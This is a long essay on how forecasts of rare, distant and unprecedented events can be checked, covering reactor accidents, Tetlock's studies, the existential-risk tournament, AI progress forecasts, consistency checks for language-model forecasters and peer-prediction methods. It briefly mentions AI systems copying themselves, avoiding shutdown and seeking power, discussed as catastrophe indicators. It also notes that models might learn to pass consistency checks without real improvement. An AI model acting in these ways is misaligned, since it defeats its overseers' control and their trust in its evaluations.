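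Two further conditions matter more for small probabilities than for large ones. The events must be unrelated, since a single financial crisis could make twenty 1% forecasts about banks come true together. The record of outcomes must also be almost free of errors, because wrongly recording one non-event in a hundred as an event roughly doubles the apparent frequency of events that happen 1% of the time.

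### Reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have forecast rare accidents for half a century, and their forecasts can now be compared with the record. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which means listing the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimating how often each step occurs, and adding up the frequencies of the chains. The total is a frequency per reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares these frequencies with experience.

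In 1975 a US government study known as WASH-1400 estimated that a fleet of 100 reactors would have about five core-melt accidents per thousand years, or one per 20,000 reactor-years. Four years later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. This is the only such accident in the roughly 3,840 reactor-years that Siu and colleagues count for US reactors of the common type. At the forecast rate, the chance of at least one accident over those reactor-years was 17%, so the accident is only weak evidence against the forecast. A rival forecast of one per 4,000 reactor-years would have given exactly one accident a 37% chance, against 16% for WASH-1400.

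Siu and colleagues use this record to estimate a rate of about one per 3,300 reactor-years, with a 90% range from one per 100,000 to one per 1,250. More recent risk assessments of 61 US reactors average one per 20,000. This matches WASH-1400's figure largely by coincidence, because WASH-1400 did not estimate the risk from earthquakes, fires and floods. The 90% range includes WASH-1400's forecast, but it would also include forecasts several times higher or lower.

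Counting accidents worldwide gives a longer record and makes the forecasts look worse, but the result depends on how accidents are counted. The table is based on 15,400 reactor-years, which Siu and colleagues take from one published estimate, and an assumed true rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 (an early US reactor), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and three reactors at Fukushima | 6 | 0.015% |
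| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 0.8% |
| The same, without Fermi 1 | 3 | 4% |

One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so counting them as separate accidents overstates the evidence. Even the lowest count suggests that a rate of one per 20,000 is too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

Siu and colleagues object that the worldwide average treats every reactor in every decade as a draw from the same population. Designs, sites and regulators differ, and operators change their plants after each accident. Risk assessments of US boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20. Siu and colleagues wrote for a regulator that relies on these assessments, but their objection is sound. Using a narrower class of reactors makes the forecasts harder to check, though, because its record is shorter. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors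 would take more than 6,000 years to have 31 accidents, and the reactors would change in that time.

The US record contains no cases of a still rarer accident, a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one per 1,280 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues report an upper limit of about one per 10,000, and most of the difference comes from what they assumed before using the record. They warn that such estimates are especially uncertain when no events have occurred.

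Engineers can check the parts of a risk assessment more easily than the total. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to have a record, and pumps resemble one another much more than plants do. The Commission's studies found that the recorded failure rates of selected components broadly agreed with the rates used in the assessments. For whole safety systems, the records and the assessments agreed reasonably well for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data on the fifth.

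A risk estimate can be wrong even when each of its parts is accurate, because the list of failure chains may be incomplete. In 1975 a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. WASH-1400, published the same year, analyzed the risk from that fire only briefly, and engineers developed detailed fire models afterwards. A French study later showed that the risk while a reactor is shut down can be comparable to the risk at full power, which prompted the Commission to study shutdown accidents at two US plants. The top of a published range is often ten or more times the bottom, and even these ranges typically leave out accidents that nobody has thought of.

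## Unprecedented and distant events

A large earthquake is rare in any one town, but seismologists can count earthquakes elsewhere. A novel event has no past cases, so forecasters cannot start from its base rate. For example, no AI system had solved a Millennium Prize Problem until September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000.

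A base rate borrowed from similar events depends on the reference class. By mid-2026, human mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years. At that pace, the chance that they solve one of the other six in a given year is about 4%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the prizes, roughly 100 years on average. Counting from when the problems were first posed lowers the chance to about 1% a year, and neither figure includes work by AI.

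Distance is a separate difficulty from novelty. Nigeria's population in 2050 is a distant question but hardly a novel one, since demographers have made and checked many population forecasts. The chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 is both distant and novel. Anyone judging such a forecast now has to rely on the forecaster's record on nearer or more ordinary questions. That record is useful only if the skill carries over, and few records are long enough to show whether it does.

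### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

The most direct evidence on long-range forecasting would be forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, a funder that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants. He found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining reliable. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources researchers found had no figures for exactly that year.

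Even precise, checkable forecasts usually lack probabilities, and without them calibration can't be judged. If half of a person's predictions come true, the person was well calibrated if they gave each one 50% and very poorly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. Old forecasting exercises also rarely allow a comparison with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, so a forecaster could do well by choosing easy questions. In many of them, nobody seems to have planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

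Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study that aimed to grade at least 400 old long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, but Tetlock published the results in 2005, before any of its 25-year forecasts came due.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

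In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions concerned things that change slowly. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan or Brazil, would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Within 25 years, the events had happened in five of the 42 proliferation questions (21 per group) and nine of the 40 border questions.

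In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured the forecasters' discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about one that did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC ignores calibration because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast would not change it.

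On nuclear proliferation, specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 for five-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On average, specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and generalists gave it 51%. Specialists also gave Iraq, which did not go nuclear, a lower chance than generalists did (37% against 49%). On borders, specialists had no significant advantage, and the AUC for both groups fell from about 0.86 at five years to about 0.75 at 25.

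One explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues take from the political scientist Treisman, is that expertise helps when a process has regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to do the same.

The evidence for the specialists' advantage is weaker than it appears. The five yes answers come from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. The significance test treated 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, though a country that has gone nuclear within five years has also done so within 25. Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

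The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a nearly unprecedented event that had last happened in 1945. For the next 25 years, proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% and generalists 18%. No one used one, so the specialists had the better Brier score. But this is only weak evidence that they were better forecasters, because they had given that outcome an 89% chance and the generalists 82%, a ratio of 1.09 to 1. The better score also doesn't help in choosing between the groups' 100-year forecasts, which were almost the same, averaging 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues add that a surprise nuclear attack would have hurt the specialists' scores more, since they had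 given it a lower probability.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to link short-run accuracy to forecasts of unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with time horizons from the next few years to 2100.

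By mid-2025, 38 questions had settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

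Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

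| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

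The tournament's main question was whether the more accurate participants held different views on the long-run risks. They did not, since the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome is distant.

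### What 38 questions can show

Thirty-eight questions are very few for comparing forecasters. With 38 yes-or-no questions at even odds, the usual test has 80% power only if one forecaster correctly says 50% and the other is off by about 45 points, for example by saying 95%. The tournament's questions about quantities carry more information than yes-or-no questions, but some of the questions are related and so provide less independent evidence. Having 169 participants does not solve the problem, because they all forecast the same 38 outcomes, and one unexpected trend can favor a whole group.

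If the four AI results were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities, and the outcomes would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But all four depend largely on how fast AI models improved after 2022. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds favoring the experts are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The lack of a correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because luck in a short record shrinks any measured correlation toward zero. Suppose luck accounts for four fifths of the variation in participants' accuracy scores, and the true correlation between skill and some view about risk is 0.3. The measured correlation would be about 0.13 on average, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it more than half the time. Still, the result makes a strong link between skill and views on risk unlikely.

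Even a clear correlation would have shown only which side the better short-run forecasters were on, not that they were right about 2100. Nuño Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that short questions teach forecasters that things usually change more slowly than people expect, and that this lesson may mislead them over decades. The success of the no-change rule in the tournament fits this concern, because that rule gives 0% to anything unprecedented.

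Even the final outcome may be little help in judging forecasts. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a group of skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the skeptics will have given that outcome 99.88% and the experts 80%. The evidence would then favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1, although the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

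### One failed forecast of 5%

Forecasts of AI progress are a faster test of whether skill carries over, because AI often does unprecedented things and the results come quickly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

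Suppose a rival had said 50%, ten times the forecasters' probability. By Bayes' rule, the event's occurrence then multiplies the odds in the rival's favor by ten. How far trust in the forecasters should fall depends on how much trust there was at the start. In the table, trust means the probability that the forecasters' number was the right one rather than the rival's.

| Trust in the forecasters before | After AI solved a problem | If AI had solved none that year |
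|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 66% |
| 90% | 47% | 94% |
| 99% | 91% | 99.5% |

Someone with no reason to prefer either should now strongly favor the rival, but someone who had 99% trust in the forecasters, because of a long and excellent record on similar questions, should still favor them. These forecasters' record was on other subjects, however, so it is unclear whether 99% trust was ever justified for AI.

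One miss cannot settle whether forecasters are well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of 14 unrelated events has a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Events that don't happen are also evidence. When the forecasters say 5% and the rival says 50%, each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in the forecasters' favor by 1.9. Four of these outweigh one event that does happen, which multiplies the odds in the rival's favor by 10.

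People also discuss this forecast because it failed, while 5% forecasts of events that didn't happen rarely get written about. With enough commentators, someone will have given almost any surprise a 50% chance, so the rival should also be judged on a full record.

The question's exact wording also matters, because the factor of ten assumes that publishing a solution is enough for a yes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems but no one had received the prizes. If the question had required the institute's recognition by the end of 2026, 5% would have been too high.

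For a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2% reflected the two-year wait more than any view about mathematics. It will probably earn an excellent score, since the institute that judges solutions cannot accept one from September 2026 before late 2028. But a reader who took it as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

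### The claim that AI forecasts are too slow

The failed forecast would matter more if it were part of a pattern, and some people think it is. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in which methods that work elsewhere fail. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

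| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

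Todd's two benchmark forecasts were already higher than most. Forecasts about mathematics had been wrong for longer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054. Seventeen forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median of December 2035 for a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed publication. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

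However, the forecasts in the table mostly failed for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued. As with the four AI results in the tournament, counting every benchmark as a separate failure exaggerates the evidence for a lasting bias. Todd also reports correcting the mistake by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterward, which is consistent with having the wrong trend rather than being unable to forecast AI.

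Some experts deny that there is any anomaly, and not all AI forecasts have been too slow. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, described very fast progress toward superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, though it was too fast.

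The direction of the error also depends on what people measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An estimate based on benchmarks was 33 times the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% reliability in real use, and the AI 2027 scenario's figure was 111 times that length. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on test scores while overestimating progress on practical work. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

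An older survey, from 2016, looks better than the one from 2024. In it, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, looking back after ChatGPT appeared, judged their predictions "just right" overall. The 2024 survey's estimate of about 2054 shows that a good collective record in one period may guarantee little in the next.

Skill at forecasting AI's technical progress may not carry over to forecasting its effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and judged that its technical forecasts, such as chatbots developing into agents, had mostly held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. This is one forecaster's work, and Nardo's judgment of it is partly subjective. But the most important long-range questions about AI,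 including whether it will cause a catastrophe, depend on how governments and companies respond to it as well as on what the technology can do, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks reflects only part of the skill needed to answer them.

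## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Forecasts about distant events can take decades to check against outcomes, so researchers look for evidence they can get now. They check whether forecasts contradict one another, compare them with other people's forecasts, study related questions that will be answered sooner, and test forecasters on simulated worlds that a computer can run forward immediately.

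### Contradictions between forecasts

If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and, asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning, we know before anyone votes that at least one of these numbers is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into tests of this kind. The table lists the main ones.

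| Rule | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 50% and 60% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 40% and 55% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 30% for winning by five points, 25% for winning |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more likely than either, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 70% for each, 30% for both |
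| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 50%, 40%, and 30% for both |
| Expected evidence | The chance of A is the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by how likely B is | 25% overall, but 30% with B and 40% without |

Paleka and colleagues calculate how much money a trader could win for certain from the forecaster, so that they can measure violations of different rules in the same unit. They treat the forecasts as opening prices in a market that pays by the log score. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

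In the election example, the trader moves the two prices to x for winning and 1 − x for not winning, which are consistent. If the candidate wins, the trader earns ln(x/0.5) + ln(x/0.4). If not, the trader earns ln((1 − x)/0.5) + ln((1 − x)/0.6). The two amounts are equal when x is about 45%, and each is then about 0.01, or one cent. No other choice of x guarantees more. For forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the same steps give a guaranteed profit of

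−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Forecasts of 50% and 51% for an event and its opposite give a profit of only about 0.0001, so small differences between runs of a model have little effect. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss a total of 100% by ten points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the second pair gives a profit of about 0.057, almost six times that of the first.

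### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, with various prompts, on questions that resolved between May and August of that year. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

They then compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. On questions from forecasting platforms, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check, so models that broke this rule less tended to be more accurate. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.71. Other checks had lower correlations. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

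The 0.92 is the highest of the study's 40 correlations, which cover ten checks, two ways of measuring violations and two sets of questions, so luck probably raised it. Stronger models may also simply be better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check probably measured something more specific to forecasting. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for newer models.

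If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, removing their contradictions might improve their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions, works out which consistent prices the trader would choose, and reports those instead of the model's own answers. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, this reduced violations of the rule the system enforced, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve the Brier score.

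They also published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028. Anyone can measure a model's consistency on them today, but nobody will know until the questions settle whether consistency predicts accuracy that far ahead.

### Repairing the contradictions

The simplest way to repair inconsistent forecasts is to replace them with the nearest consistent ones, which is called projection. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) show in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* how this can make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, projection moves the first forecast from the correct 40% to 45%.

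The pair's total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025. For rules like this one, projection always brings a set of forecasts closer to the true probabilities, because those are consistent. But the improvement may be in a forecast that nobody needed.

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to repair forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with access to web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, and easier and harder versions. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them and explained its reasoning. The researchers then trained a small language model to read each group of forecasts and explanations together and revise the probabilities. The table shows the change in the Brier score on the original questions, and in violations of the rule that the probabilities of a full set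 of alternatives add up to 100%.

| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the forecasts and the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate. When the trained model was given only the numbers and not the reasoning, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as projection. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining the evidence behind related forecasts. For instance, GPT-5.1 may have looked up polls for one question and economic data for another. The trained model had also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, so the 9.3% does not measure the effect of reconciling the reasoning alone.

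Forecasters have long wanted to connect their forecasts in this way. *The shared world model behind every forecast*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, traces the idea to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, drew grids by hand showing how each future event would change the probability of the others. FutureSearch now reconciles its own forecasts through the causes they share.

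### Why a consistent forecaster can be wrong about everything

A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, including negation, paraphrase, conjunction and expected evidence. This forecaster fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, because 50% times 50% is 25%. That may be one reason the conditional check tracked accuracy better than most of the others.

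A forecaster can also pass all ten checks without knowing anything. Suppose someone writes a detailed novel about the next ten years, then gives 100% to every event in it and 0% to everything else. These forecasts satisfy every rule because the novel describes a possible world, but they could all be wrong. The rules only constrain how probabilities relate to one another, so any way of spreading probability over possible futures satisfies them, however much it differs from what actually happens. A contradiction therefore proves that some forecast is wrong, but passing the checks doesn't show that any forecast is accurate.

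Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to avoid contradictions might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

An evaluator can also score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose this for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly should predict that its median will be near the truth, and so should submit their own best estimate.

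The weakness of this argument is that people may expect something else. In an example adapted from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each wins $100 if all three give the same number, and nothing otherwise. Someone who does no work answers zero. Careful research takes $20 worth of time and leads to an answer of 500 million. The table shows what Bob gains.

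| Anna's and Charlie's answers | Bob answers zero | Bob does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero | $100 | −$20 |
| Both 500 million | $0 | $80 |
| One of each | $0 | −$20 |

Bob should answer zero if he expects the others to, and do the research if he expects them to do it. Either pattern can sustain itself, as can agreement on a figure everyone found in a quick web search, and the prize rewards all three equally.

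Karger and colleagues argue that only the researched answer survives if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three, say Anna, always does the research. The table shows that this is not quite enough, because if Charlie answers zero, Bob cannot win and so has no reason to do the research, and vice versa. Paying by distance from the other group's median has a similar problem, because one diligent person hardly moves a median. The method needs most participants to be diligent and to expect diligence from the others, which is a good reason to recruit people with strong records.

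Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that prizes depended on the Brier score, a second that prizes depended on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would be awarded at random. The first two groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. When judged by their full ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first. So people try about as hard to match a panel as to predict the actual outcomes, at least when forecasting ten quantities a few weeks ahead.

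### When the panel shares a mistake

In another study, two teams of forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies would change the total for 2020. The teams did not communicate but ranked the policies by effectiveness in a very similar order (rank correlation 0.83).

This agreement did not guarantee accuracy. In early August 2020, the two teams' combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths. The actual number was about 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their forecast. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. No one can check the ranking of policies in this way, because the United States did not carry out the hypothetical policies.

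Like other scores based on a crowd's forecast, reciprocal scoring can penalize someone who sees the crowd's mistake and reports it. A forecaster who expected 380,000 deaths in 2020, but knew that the other team expected about 280,000, would have earned the largest prize by answering 280,000. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams when only a few people are likely to have a piece of information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a certain article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. A large team helps when others find the article and believe it, but not when the whole panel misinterprets the evidence. In an anonymous survey after the study, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

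### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person answers a question and estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted.

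Suppose 40% of a large group say that a war will happen, and the average prediction was that 30% would say so. That answer scores ln(40/30), or 0.29. The opposite answer scores ln(60/70), or −0.15, although most people chose it. People can expect to score higher by answering honestly because those who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they expect its share of answers to exceed the average prediction. The proof assumes a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Members of a misled group can answer honestly, score well and still be wrong.

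*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters report one after another. The market has some chance of closing after each report, and it then pays nearly everyone based on the final forecast. If that forecast is r, someone who said p receives r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p), which is the log score with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If the final forecast is 80%, someone who said 70% scores −0.53 and someone who said 50% scores −0.69.

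The last forecaster's report can reasonably stand in for the truth because they can draw on the earlier reports as well as their own information. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance should expect a better-informed person's forecast to average 70%, since any reason to expect a higher one would be a reason to raise their own. Stating 70% is therefore the best choice, as long as the forecaster trusts later participants to be honest. But the last forecaster, like any panel, can only know what someone in the market has found out.

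*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies this design as a form of peer prediction and considers "market" a misnomer for it. The paper is more skeptical of settling an ordinary prediction market on its own final price. People would then buy a contract only because they expected others to pay more for it, as in a financial bubble. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications took much longer than planned. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but this is no evidence for the method because the traders had believed that the results would determine their payments.

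### Nearer questions that bear on a distant one

Another approach is to find an early indicator, a question that will be settled soon and whose answer should change the long-run estimate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring to choose such questions, since no outcome shows how informative a question was.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave this task to the two groups described in the previous section, the experts worried about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the skeptics. In spring 2023, 11 people from each group spent eight weeks looking for the questions whose answers they expected to change their minds the most. Most of these questions would be settled by 2030.

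The institute gives an example of a worried participant who starts with a 25% estimate of the risk of catastrophe and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. These numbers satisfy the rule of expected evidence, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. They also imply that the event is about five times as likely in a future without a catastrophe (25%) as in one with a catastrophe (5%).

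An informative indicator needs both a reasonable chance of going either way and a large effect on the estimate. The expected improvement in the Brier score on the distant question equals the average squared change in the estimate, which here is 0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047², or about 0.009. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the estimate from 25% to 90% gives an expected improvement of only about 0.004, because it will probably not happen and its absence would lower the estimate only to 24.3%.

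Even good indicators were weak. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve the expected Brier score by 0.1875, about 20 times as much as the indicator in the example. The institute reports that at least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as knowing the outcome.

Indicators that would bring the two groups closer together were no stronger. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The typical worried participant and the typical skeptic were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to reduce this gap to about 21.5 points. The institute notes that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find a single question that would resolve their disagreement, because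 if one existed, they would probably already disagree less.

The worried participants found research on aligning AI with human intentions most informative, while the skeptics found lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways most informative. Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, which again raises the problem of relying on a panel.

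An indicator's outcome tests only part of the reasoning. In the example, the 2030 outcome can be used to score the 20%, but the estimates of 6.2% and 29.7% will remain untested until 2100. Someone could forecast every indicator well and still be wrong about what the indicators mean. AI systems may be especially weak at judging this. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in late 2026 that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

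### Simulated worlds that can be replayed

Conditional questions are hard to score in the real world because only one of the two possible histories happens. They are also easy to confuse with questions about causes. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win.

A game can be replayed, which solves both problems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and answers questions about the next 30 to 210 turns, such as whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities. The computer then plays on and settles every question right away. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the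 saved game, change one thing (such as a civilization's form of government) and continue from there.

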